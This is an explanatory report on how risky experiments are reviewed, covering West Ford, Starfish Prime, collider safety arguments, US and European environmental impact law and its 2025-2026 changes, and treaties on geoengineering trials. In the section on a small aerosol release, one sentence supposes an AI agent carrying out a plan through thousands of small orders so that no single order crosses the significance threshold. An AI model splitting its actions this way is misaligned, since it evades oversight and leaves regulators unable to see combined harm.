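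The dispute did influence international law. A 1963 UN declaration called for consultation before any space activity likely to interfere harmfully with the activities of other states, and Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made this binding. Barentine traces the provision to the astronomers' objections, though it requires much less than they had asked for in 1961. A government that expects its project to cause harmful interference must consult first, and other governments may request consultation, but the project can go ahead without their consent.

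### Starfish Prime

Between the two West Ford launches, the United States did far more damage in orbit with a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric nuclear testing in August 1961, and the United States responded with a series of high-altitude tests called Operation Fishbowl. On 9 July 1962, after two failed launches in June, it carried out Starfish Prime, the largest nuclear explosion ever set off in outer space.

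The explosion's electromagnetic pulse was far stronger than predicted and disturbed electronics on the ground hundreds of kilometres away. According to Barentine, the explosion also damaged or permanently disabled a third of the active communications satellites then in orbit.

Scientists had complained about such tests before. In 1958 the military secretly exploded nuclear weapons in space under the name Operation Argus, so many researchers did not know why the upper atmosphere contained extra electrons in the following weeks. That episode was one reason Lincoln Laboratory consulted astronomers so early about the needles. But only the US government could call off its nuclear tests, and it was competing with an adversary. Outside scientists had no comparable way to impose conditions. Starfish even strengthened the military case for West Ford, since a belt of copper wire has no electronics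 to damage. Nuclear tests in space stayed legal for both superpowers until the treaty of August 1963, which also banned them in the atmosphere and under water.

West Ford drew protests from several countries and did no measurable harm to astronomy, while Starfish disabled satellites, so the amount of protest was a poor guide to the danger. Comparing the predictions is more useful. West Ford's designers could calculate the needles' brightness and orbits well, while the forecast for Starfish's nuclear pulse was badly wrong.

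### The colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

A collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and makes them collide head-on. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), journalists and readers writing to the press asked whether it might destroy the planet. People later had the same worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

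The feared mechanisms were all hypothetical. A collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them into more of the same matter until it had consumed the Earth. A collision might also make a microscopic black hole that grew instead of evaporating. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.

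Brookhaven commissioned a review from Wit Busza and three other physicists, and a second group, led by Alvaro de Rújula of CERN, published its own analysis. For the LHC, CERN's management requested a report in 2003 and an update in 2008. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four from CERN's theory division and one from an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

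Both laboratories had theoretical reasons to think the mechanisms impossible, as well as an argument from cosmic rays that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years, and some collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these very energetic particles arrive per square centimetre per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and lifetime, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone without destroying the planet.

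This argument doesn't account for the speed of the particles produced. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and may pass straight through the planet. When two beams collide head-on, their momentum roughly cancels, so a new particle may be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival therefore provides little evidence about the danger from slow particles.

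Ellis and colleagues closed the gap for black holes by considering charged and neutral ones separately. Charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if they started fast, so the survival of both bodies is evidence against dangerous ones. Neutral black holes could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If cosmic rays produced dangerous black holes, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see many very old ones.

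Strangelets were harder to rule out, because a fast one might break up before it slowed down. For RHIC, de Rújula's group looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would eventually have ended up in new stars and made them explode, and astronomers do not see the extra explosions. This argument avoids assuming that a fast strangelet would survive slowing down, but it assumes instead that strangelets would last long enough to be caught up in a star.

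### Kent's calculation

De Rújula's group concluded that the chance of a sudden catastrophe during RHIC's ten years was below 2 in 100 million. They called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

A risk at the limit would amount to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. A risk-averse person should like the gamble even less than the certain loss.

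The limit is an upper bound based on evidence from the stars, and the true risk may well be zero, as Kent accepts. He objected that physicists and officials had presented the limit as reassuring enough by itself. De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. De Rújula's group also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. If the risk were at the limit of 2 in 100 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%, so the limit did not show that such a long run was safe.

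The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake. The first version of their review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism they removed such statements, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and tightened the weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. They maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient without any of these numbers. That position may be sound, but the public had heard a different argument. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

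Kent based his limit for acceptable risk on a British rule for nuclear waste, under which a chance of more than one in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaled up to everyone alive, that gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural danger does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. His strict limit is also open to challenge, since it leaves out the benefits of the research. It is easier to accept his advice to agree on the limit in advance, do the safety research long before the start date, and include experts with no stake in the experiment.

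### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent took the calculated limits as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far to trust such a figure when the argument behind it might contain a mistake. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

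P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about 1 in a million.

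A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. The three authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals in the field received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet argument for RHIC had around 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Nuclear weapons designers made a serious mistake of this kind before the 1954 Castle Bravo test. Their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, with fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

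RHIC's safety case also had a flaw, which its reviewers had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if planets were often destroyed, the few remaining observers would see an unbroken record of survival, so the Earth's own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and still found a risk below 1 in 10¹² per year, so the review's conclusion held.

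The method's main weakness is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument failed, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If the guess is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the correction shrinks to 1 in 10 billion and hardly matters. An experiment may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The formula is therefore better for showing that a stated risk of 1 in a billion deserves little trust than for producing a better estimate.

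It also shows that independent arguments would help. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC's safety case on black holes comes close to this: they should evaporate; if they don't, they should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun; and if they are neutral, the old dense stars rule out the dangerous ones. These arguments share some physics, so their chances of error do not simply multiply. Ord and colleagues also recommend a second team whose job is to argue that the danger is real. They thought people from several disciplines needed to analyse the LHC further before it started, but expected it to go ahead without this. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, as the physicists predicted, but that is only weak evidence about risks this small.

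### Posner's review board

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, proposed a permanent federal board that would review research projects in listed fields, such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, for catastrophic risks. The board could forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. This power went beyond Kent's advice, which would have changed who did the reviewing.

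One objection is that "undue" leaves the hardest question open, since nobody has agreed on an acceptable chance of destroying the world. Another is that the people best able to check a calculation about strangelets are particle physicists, many of whom want the collider to run. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the worst errors in the RHIC papers were in elementary reasoning about risk, and a competent statistician without training in physics could have caught them.

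A national board has more serious limits. An American board could have stopped RHIC but not the LHC. It would also probably have had little access to secret weapons work such as the Trinity test and Starfish Prime. The physicist Edward Purcell, who defended West Ford in 1962, made the related argument that if no weighing of risks can ever justify an irreversible action, responsible people will be blocked and irresponsible ones will carry on. A board would also have reasons to be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but would seldom notice a discovery it had prevented.

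Posner's proposal nevertheless addresses a real weakness in these reviews. The proponents of the experiments mostly chose the reviewers. The bomb project relied on its own physicists, CERN's management commissioned a panel drawn largely from its own staff, and Brookhaven chose who wrote its report. Statutory environmental assessment and the advisory committees for climate trials have met versions of the same problem. The insiders' main conclusions about the physics were correct, and they often understood the subject better than anyone else, but they had little reason to ask for a delay. West Ford came closest to an outside review, because the Space Science Board, not the laboratory, appointed the committees. Villard's committee was also the only official review panel in these cases known to have recommended cancelling an experiment, and it withdrew that advice within two months.

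## Environmental impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment makes review a routine legal step, whereas physicists and officials improvised their safety reviews for one experiment at a time. Before a public authority approves a project, someone has to study its likely effects and the alternatives to it, and publish the results. The United States started the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Nearly every country now has some version of the practice.

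### From screening to monitoring

Suppose a power company wants to dam a river. The permitting authority first screens the project, deciding whether it needs a full study. Some laws list types of project that always need one. For other projects, officials consider the size, the place and the likely effects. Most projects go no further. In the US, about 95% of federal reviews end in a categorical exclusion, according to estimates reported in 2014 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. These exclusions cover kinds of action that an agency has already judged harmless, such as maintaining a footpath. If an action isn't excluded and the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it writes a short environmental assessment. Fewer than 1% of reviews lead to a full environmental impact statement.

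The next step is scoping, in which the authority decides what the study will cover, usually after hearing from other agencies and from residents. If the study of the dam stops at the edge of the reservoir, it will leave out the salmon fishery at the river mouth.

The study must then compare the dam with alternatives, such as a smaller dam or a different site. One alternative is always to build nothing, which is the baseline for measuring the effects of the others. Since 2023, US agencies have also had to describe any environmental harm that would result from not acting. For aerosol injection, that harm would include the warming that the aerosol could have prevented.

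Specialists predict the effects of each alternative. For a dam, hydrologists model the flow and biologists survey the fish. In the EU the company writes the report at its own expense, using competent experts, and the authority must have enough expertise of its own to check the work. In the US the agency is legally responsible for the study, but it often has a contractor write it at the company's expense. Since 2023 the company may also prepare the study itself under the agency's supervision. The Energy Department's contractors charged a median of $1.4 million per statement between 2003 and 2012, but a few very expensive statements raised the average to $6.6 million. Consultants who hope for more work have a reason not to displease the company, much as CERN's physicists had a stake in the collider they were reviewing.

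The authority publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. It then approves the dam, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as adding a fish ladder. Once the dam is running, the operator should monitor its effects so that officials can compare them with the predictions. NEPA does not generally require monitoring, so an American agency that wants it normally has to make it a condition of the permit, and the operator then pays for it.

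### A duty to study, with no power to forbid

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the human environment. A private dam counts because it needs a federal licence. A project that needs no federal permit, money or land falls outside the Act, even if its effects are large.

The statement must cover the project's foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, the alternatives, and the relationship between short-term use and long-term productivity. It must also list the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources the project would involve. This requirement is the closest thing in the procedure to a test of reversibility, but it is weak because Congress set no limit on such commitments and attached no consequence to large ones. Many statements cover them in a few paragraphs about fuel, concrete and land.

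In 2023 Congress also inserted the word "Federal" before "resources". Unlike a national forest, the monsoon over India is not a federal resource, so an agency could argue that it need not list a lasting change to the monsoon as an irreversible commitment. The change would still belong among the foreseeable effects.

An agency that completes an environmental review may still choose the most harmful alternative. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) explains that finishing a review does not itself grant or deny approval, because separate laws generally govern the permit. In 1989 the Supreme Court wrote that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

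The Tellico Dam in Tennessee illustrates the difference between requiring an impact statement and forbidding harm. In 1972 a court stopped work on the dam because the Tennessee Valley Authority had not written an adequate environmental impact statement. The authority wrote one, and in late 1973 the court let construction resume. A few months earlier a biologist had found a small fish, the snail darter, in the river, and in 1975 the government listed it as endangered. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the almost finished dam under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids some kinds of harm. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and the reservoir soon flooded the valley.

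Even without a veto, the procedure gives opponents evidence and time. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against recent reforms, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) points out that the review period lets environmental groups organise and inform the public before the decision.

Developers mostly complain about the delay. Final impact statements used to average 661 pages, and a typical one took 2.8 years, though figures for the time depend on the period and on where the count stops. The White House's average for 2010 to 2018, counted up to the final decision, was 4.5 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023) summarises the limits Congress set in 2023 as part of a deal to raise the debt ceiling. A statement can now be up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is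 extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to finish it. The shorter environmental assessment is limited to 75 pages and one year.

Appendices do not count towards the page limit, and an agency may extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, though the applicant can ask a court to enforce the deadline. These limits make more sense for a power line than for an intervention nobody has tried before, where collecting the missing data might take several years.

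### Narrower American reviews since 2025

Since early 2025, the White House, the Supreme Court and Congress have each narrowed the environmental reviews that American agencies must do or weakened the consequences of doing them badly.

For nearly 50 years the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, kept the agencies' procedures consistent through a common set of regulations. It withdrew them with an interim rule in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the council's replacement guidance. Under this guidance, agencies should seek public comment only when the law requires it and should avoid the concept of cumulative effects, the combined effects of a project and everything else affecting the same environment. The Interior Department also introduced an optional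 procedure for energy projects that aims to complete a full environmental impact statement in 28 days.

The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. A group of Utah counties and a railway company wanted to build an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, bound for refineries on the Gulf Coast. The federal board that licenses railways studied the effects of the line itself, but not those of the extra drilling or the refining. An appeals court found this inadequate because the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production.

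The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that an agency need not study separate projects, particularly when it does not regulate them or when private parties would start them. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of a study. Distance alone does not excuse an agency from studying a project's own effects, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Three of the eight justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the board did not need to study the oil because it could not reject the railway over what the trains would carry.

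Kranz and Perls warn that the decision may make it harder to distinguish separate projects from segmentation, the unlawful practice of dividing one project into pieces so that each looks harmless. Courts have traditionally asked whether a piece would be worth building by itself. Now they must also defer to the agency's view of where one project ends and the next begins.

The SPEED Act, a bill in Congress, would have written similar limits into NEPA. The House passed it by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee, according to GovInfo, the government's document archive. Congress instead enacted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which contains several of the same ideas, and President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

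Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that challengers now have 150 days to sue over an environmental review, instead of up to six years, and that only those who commented on the review can sue. A court that finds the review flawed can send it back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

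The change in remedy matters most for projects that are hard to reverse. An agency that discovers a year late that it misjudged the noise from a road can still order a noise barrier, but if it misjudged a dam, the valley may be flooded before the corrected study appears. Bookbinder, who analysed the bill as introduced, objects that the permit stays in force while the agency fixes its errors and that judges cannot issue preliminary injunctions for NEPA violations. But Bookbinder concedes that this changes less than it seems to, because agencies usually reach the same decision after correcting a study, which had already made judges reluctant to cancel permits.

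Bookbinder objects mainly that the bill would prevent officials from tightening a permit's terms later, even if circumstances changed. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that making permits harder to revoke was a priority for renewable-energy groups and for Democrats angry at the Trump administration's obstruction. A wind farm's effects are fairly predictable, so its owner may reasonably want fixed terms. But an aerosol release would produce a great deal of new information in its first year, and fixed terms would prevent officials from using it.

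The bill also narrowed what agencies study. As introduced, it directed them to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project, and to leave out those of separate existing or future projects (Waters, 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). The Supreme Court had left agencies free to study more. The substitute text from November, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes NEPA as a procedure for considering effects on the human environment "of the United States". The 2023 amendments had already excluded federal activities whose effects lie entirely outside American jurisdiction. Most of the people living under a stratospheric aerosol layer would also be outside that jurisdiction.

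### European rules and the Espoo Convention

The European Union has required environmental impact assessments since 1985. One annex to its directive lists projects that always need an assessment, such as motorways, refineries and large dams. A second annex lists projects for which national authorities must decide whether an assessment is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds. The authority must give a reasoned conclusion about a project's significant effects, and since 2014 any approval must include monitoring of significant harm where appropriate. As in the US, the authority may approve a harmful project once it has taken the assessment into account, unless another law prevents it.

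European judges have been fairly strict about size thresholds for environmental assessment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had exempted peat extraction and other projects below certain sizes. No Irish peat project had ever been assessed, although machines were steadily removing bogs of conservation value. The court held that a government may not defeat the purpose of the EU's assessment directive by ignoring the cumulative effect of small projects.

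The directive might not require any assessment of aerosol flights from an existing runway, even if they changed rainfall on another continent. Neither annex mentions aerosol, and in a 2011 case about Brussels Airport the same court held that renewing an airport's operating permit is not a "project" if it involves no works that physically alter the site.

The 1991 Espoo Convention deals with environmental effects that cross borders. If a listed activity is likely to cause significant harm in another member country, the government planning it must notify that country no later than it informs its own public. If the neighbour wants to take part, it receives the assessment, its residents can comment on equal terms with those of the first country, and the two governments consult about alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The first government does not need the neighbour's consent, but it must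 take due account of the results and send the neighbour its final decision with reasons.

When two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission of scientific experts. Romania was the first to do so, after Ukraine began dredging a shipping canal through the Danube Delta in 2004. The commission concluded in 2006 that significant cross-border harm was likely. The finding was credible, but dredging was already well under way, so it came too late to inform the decision to begin. The member states later found Ukraine in breach of the convention.

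Most of the convention's members are European. The United States signed but never ratified it. The convention's list of activities was written with fixed industrial sites in mind, though members can agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed.

### What international law requires of every state

States outside Espoo still have duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind governments whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, set out these duties in July 2025 in answer to a General Assembly question about greenhouse gas emissions. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) is not binding, but other courts and governments give such opinions great weight.

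A state's central duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. It must use all the means at its disposal, a standard called due diligence. The significance of a risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together, and the greater they are, the more the state must do. Wealthier and more capable states must also do more. A state has to regulate private operators as well as its own agencies, so it could not excuse itself by pointing out that a start-up had released the aerosol.

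Assessment is part of this diligence. In earlier cases the court had required an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that might cause significant harm across a border. It now described that requirement as part of a more general rule that states must assess environmental risks. Customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so each state decides this in its own law, taking into account the size of the project and the likely harm. For greenhouse gases, the court thought it reasonable to cover many activities with a general procedure, but thought it important to assess particularly significant projects individually as well.

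Notification is a more limited duty. A state must notify other states and consult them in good faith when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to work out how to prevent that harm. The court added that consultation is particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. It did not require the consulted states to consent.

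The court was not asked about solar geoengineering, so applying its remarks to that subject requires inference, but two of them fit closely. It said that states should use technologies that pose further risks with "prudence and caution", and that sharing information helps to prevent a measure against climate change from itself causing harm across borders. It would be hard to argue that a government could start a full aerosol programme without an assessment or without telling anyone.

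The opinion also conflicts with the direction of American policy. The court said that states must assess the possible cumulative effects of planned activities, because activities that are insignificant alone may do significant harm together. Five months earlier, the White House had advised its agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative effects.

How a court might enforce these duties is less clear. In 2015 the same court found that Costa Rica had broken the duty to assess by building a road of about 160 km along the San Juan River without first studying the risk to neighbouring Nicaragua. Studies written after construction had begun did not count. But Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm, so its only remedy was the court's declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully.

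### A small aerosol release

Suppose a US agency wants to fund one flight that would release 15 tonnes of material in the stratosphere. The Royal Society describes a full programme in which each flight carries this load and about 10 million tonnes a year produce 1°C of cooling. The trial would release 0.00015% of that annual amount. If cooling were proportional to the quantity, the flight would cool the planet by about 0.0000015°C, far too little to measure. The agency could properly write a short assessment, find no significant effect and go ahead. If a private company paid for the flight and needed no federal permit for the release, NEPA would not apply.

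The full programme would consist of about 1,800 such flights a day, or 657,000 a year. An agency that assessed each flight separately would find no significant effect from any of them, even though together they would cool the planet by 1°C. The rules against segmentation exist to prevent this. They work reasonably well if a single agency reviews all the flights as one proposal, but much less well if many firms or governments each fly a few. If an AI agent carries out a plan through thousands of small orders, each order could likewise fall below the threshold for a significant effect.

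American legislation also includes a modest safeguard on exclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill allowed an agency to combine two or more categorical exclusions for one action, but not overlapping ones that depend on size, area or cost. Otherwise an agency could have exempted a large project by combining several small exemptions.

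A trial can also make a later programme possible. The flight might test a nozzle that every later aircraft would use, and the money and careers invested in the trial might create a lobby for the next step. Segmentation rules do not cover this, because one research flight is worth doing by itself. After *Seven County*, an agency could leave full deployment out of the assessment by treating it as a separate project that someone else might start later.

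There are good reasons to allow a trial to be assessed separately from the full programme. The trial may show that the nozzle doesn't work, and scientists would need the results of the flight to predict the effects of worldwide deployment. But if nobody has to study the programme until somebody proposes to start it, the first full assessment may come after years of investment, when stopping has become expensive.

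Quantity is also a poor guide to danger for some materials. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a small field trial in California of bacteria genetically altered to protect crops from frost. The amount was tiny, but bacteria multiply and travel. The following year an appeals court agreed that the National Institutes of Health had not properly considered how far the bacteria might spread. After further reviews, the first trials took place in 1987 and caused no harm. A limit on tonnes makes more sense for sulphur dioxide, which does not reproduce, but the case shows that a short review has to explain why a small amount is safe.

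### Assessing the whole programme

The usual remedy for both problems is programmatic assessment, in which an agency studies a whole programme before approving its parts. The first study covers the combined effects and the broad alternatives. Later studies of single sites or flights can refer to it and deal only with what is new, which is called tiering. The EU has required something similar for many public plans and programmes since 2004, under a separate directive on strategic environmental assessment.

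The American case most relevant to climate research concerns nuclear power. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. It planned to write an environmental impact statement for each plant but not for the research programme, since commercial reactors were still many years away. In 1973 a federal appeals court ordered a statement for the whole programme. It reasoned that the commission could commit so much money to research that the alternatives would no longer be realistic by the time anyone proposed a commercial reactor.

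The court recognised that a study can also come too early, when there is little to study, and proposed four questions for choosing the time:

1. How likely is the technology to become practical, and how soon?
2. How much useful information about its effects and alternatives already exists?
3. How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off other options?
4. How severe would the effects be if the technology came into use?

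For stratospheric aerosol injection, the fourth answer supports an early assessment. The third supports one before anyone orders purpose-built aircraft, since a single flight on a borrowed plane commits very little. The second is mixed, because modellers have studied full deployment in detail but engineers know little about the equipment. On these criteria, the best time for a first programmatic assessment would be when a government sets up a series of outdoor trials, with a revision before each large increase in scale.

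*Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) limits when a US court can require one environmental study of several related projects. The Supreme Court refused to require a regional study of coal mining on the Great Plains because no agency had proposed a regional plan. The Court did accept that an agency must consider several proposals together when they are pending at the same time and would have combined effects on a region. A government that funds one trial at a time and never announces a programme may therefore avoid the larger study. Britain's research funder ARIA has its outdoor climate trials assessed individually. Iron fertilisation has its own assessment rules under the ocean treaties.

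Programmatic studies also go out of date. Unless important new information appeared, the 2023 amendments allowed American agencies to rely on one for five years before they had to re-evaluate it. An aerosol programme might run for many decades, so its first assessment would be out of date for most of the programme.

### Whether assessments change decisions

Researchers cannot easily measure the effect of environmental impact assessment because they do not know what officials would have decided without it. Developers also change their plans early to avoid trouble, and those changes do not appear in the published study even though the law caused them.

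Individual cases show that environmental impact assessment can matter. In 1998 commenters on a draft impact statement for Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that it had neglected the risk of wildfire. The Energy Department added a fire scenario to the final version, and the laboratory cleared trees near stored radioactive waste. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of laboratory land, but the waste was safe. The delay that assessment causes has sometimes helped too. James Watkins, then energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) had prevented the government from committing too soon to the wrong technology for making tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. Watkins had waited and learned more before committing, as the option-value argument recommends.

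Broader studies find more modest effects. Christopher Wood and Carys Jones examined British planning decisions in the 1990s and found that assessment influenced the conditions and details of projects more than whether they went ahead. American court records also suggest a modest effect. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied appeals over NEPA reviews between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, the appeals ended 4.2 years after the permit was issued. Supporters of the 2026 law can cite these figures as evidence that lawsuits cause long delays and rarely succeed. However, the figures do not measure the care that agencies took because they feared a lawsuit, and the new law will reduce that fear.

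Environmental impact statements have a poor record of prediction. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared predictions in Australian statements with what monitoring later found. The numerical predictions that Buckley could test were 44% accurate on average, where 100% is a perfect match. Accuracy fell to 33% where the harm was worse than predicted. Few projects had monitoring data good enough for the comparison, so nobody knows how accurate the other projects' predictions were.

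In the United States, Paul Culhane (1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any outcome would have fitted them. For example, a forecast that a dam will have "some effect" on fish is nearly useless to the person deciding whether to build it. Both audits covered fairly familiar kinds of project, such as mines and dams, where specialists could learn from earlier examples. The first assessment of a stratospheric programme would have to rely on only models, small trials and a few volcanic eruptions.

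## Treaties on ocean and climate experiments, and actors who went ahead alone

Environmental assessment normally begins when someone proposing a project asks an authority for permission. On the high seas and in the stratosphere, often no such authority exists, or a company can pick a country with few rules. Since 2008, governments have tried to agree on rules for experiments in these shared spaces. They have made more progress on the ocean than on the atmosphere because they could build on existing treaties against dumping waste at sea.

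### What governments have agreed

Nearly every country belongs to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, though the United States does not. In 2008 its members asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small scientific studies in coastal waters. According to the conditions quoted by ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that opposes geoengineering, a study had to meet a need for specific data, undergo a thorough assessment of its effects beforehand, and not be used to sell carbon offsets. Oceanographers found the limit to coastal waters odd, since most iron-poor waters are far from land.

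In 2010 the members extended the request to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, asking governments to allow none of it until there is an adequate scientific basis and the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks have been properly considered. The text, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*, again exempts small scientific studies, this time if they take place "in a controlled setting", are justified by a need for specific data and follow a thorough assessment. It does not define "small" or "controlled". A scientist who released a kilogram of sulphur dioxide to measure how the particles form could plausibly claim the exemption, but a company that released the same amount to sell credits could not, because it would not be doing research.

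The 2010 decision is guidance and does not legally bind any government, although campaigners and some governments call it a moratorium. The members invited governments to consider it in light of their own circumstances. In a later decision, quoted in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the members noted that very few of them had reported acting on it. In 2024 they reaffirmed the 2010 decision by consensus and urged governments to implement it, according to ETC Group.

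The rules for iron fertilisation are more detailed. The London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996 control dumping at sea. In 2008 the members of both agreed that governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted an assessment framework for deciding what qualifies.

A national authority first checks that a proposed trial really is research. The method must suit the question, outside scientists must have reviewed it, the proponents must commit to publishing, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment. The proponents then describe the site, predict where the iron and the bloom will go, and estimate the likely harm to marine life. The authority consults other countries the trial might affect. It should reject or send back any proposal whose risks or uncertainties are unacceptable. Those who carry out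 an approved trial must monitor it and report the results. The 2008 and 2010 resolutions are not legally binding.

A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol would make these rules binding. Governments that accepted it could permit the marine geoengineering techniques on an agreed list only as the list allows. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which they could permit only for research. The United Kingdom was the first country to accept the amendment, according to the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the two treaties. Two-thirds of the Protocol's more than 50 members must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and only a handful have followed the United Kingdom. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that it was still not in force at that meeting, twelve years after its adoption. The IMO noted that the members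 drew up a work plan to win more ratifications. Even in force, the amendment would bind only the countries that had accepted it. The United States belongs to the Convention but not the Protocol, though its own law requires a permit for putting material in the sea.

The newest treaty, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, is binding. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reported that it reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and covers more than two-thirds of the ocean's surface, according to UN News' *Game-changing international ocean treaty comes into force* (2026). A member must screen any activity under its control on the high seas that may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or whose effects are unknown or poorly understood. It must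 carry out a full assessment if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harmful changes. An iron trial would almost certainly need screening, because scientists run such trials to study effects they understand poorly.

Other countries may comment on the assessment, but the member responsible for the activity makes the decision. That member may also rely on an equivalent assessment under another treaty, such as one that follows the London framework. The United States has signed the high-seas agreement but not ratified it.

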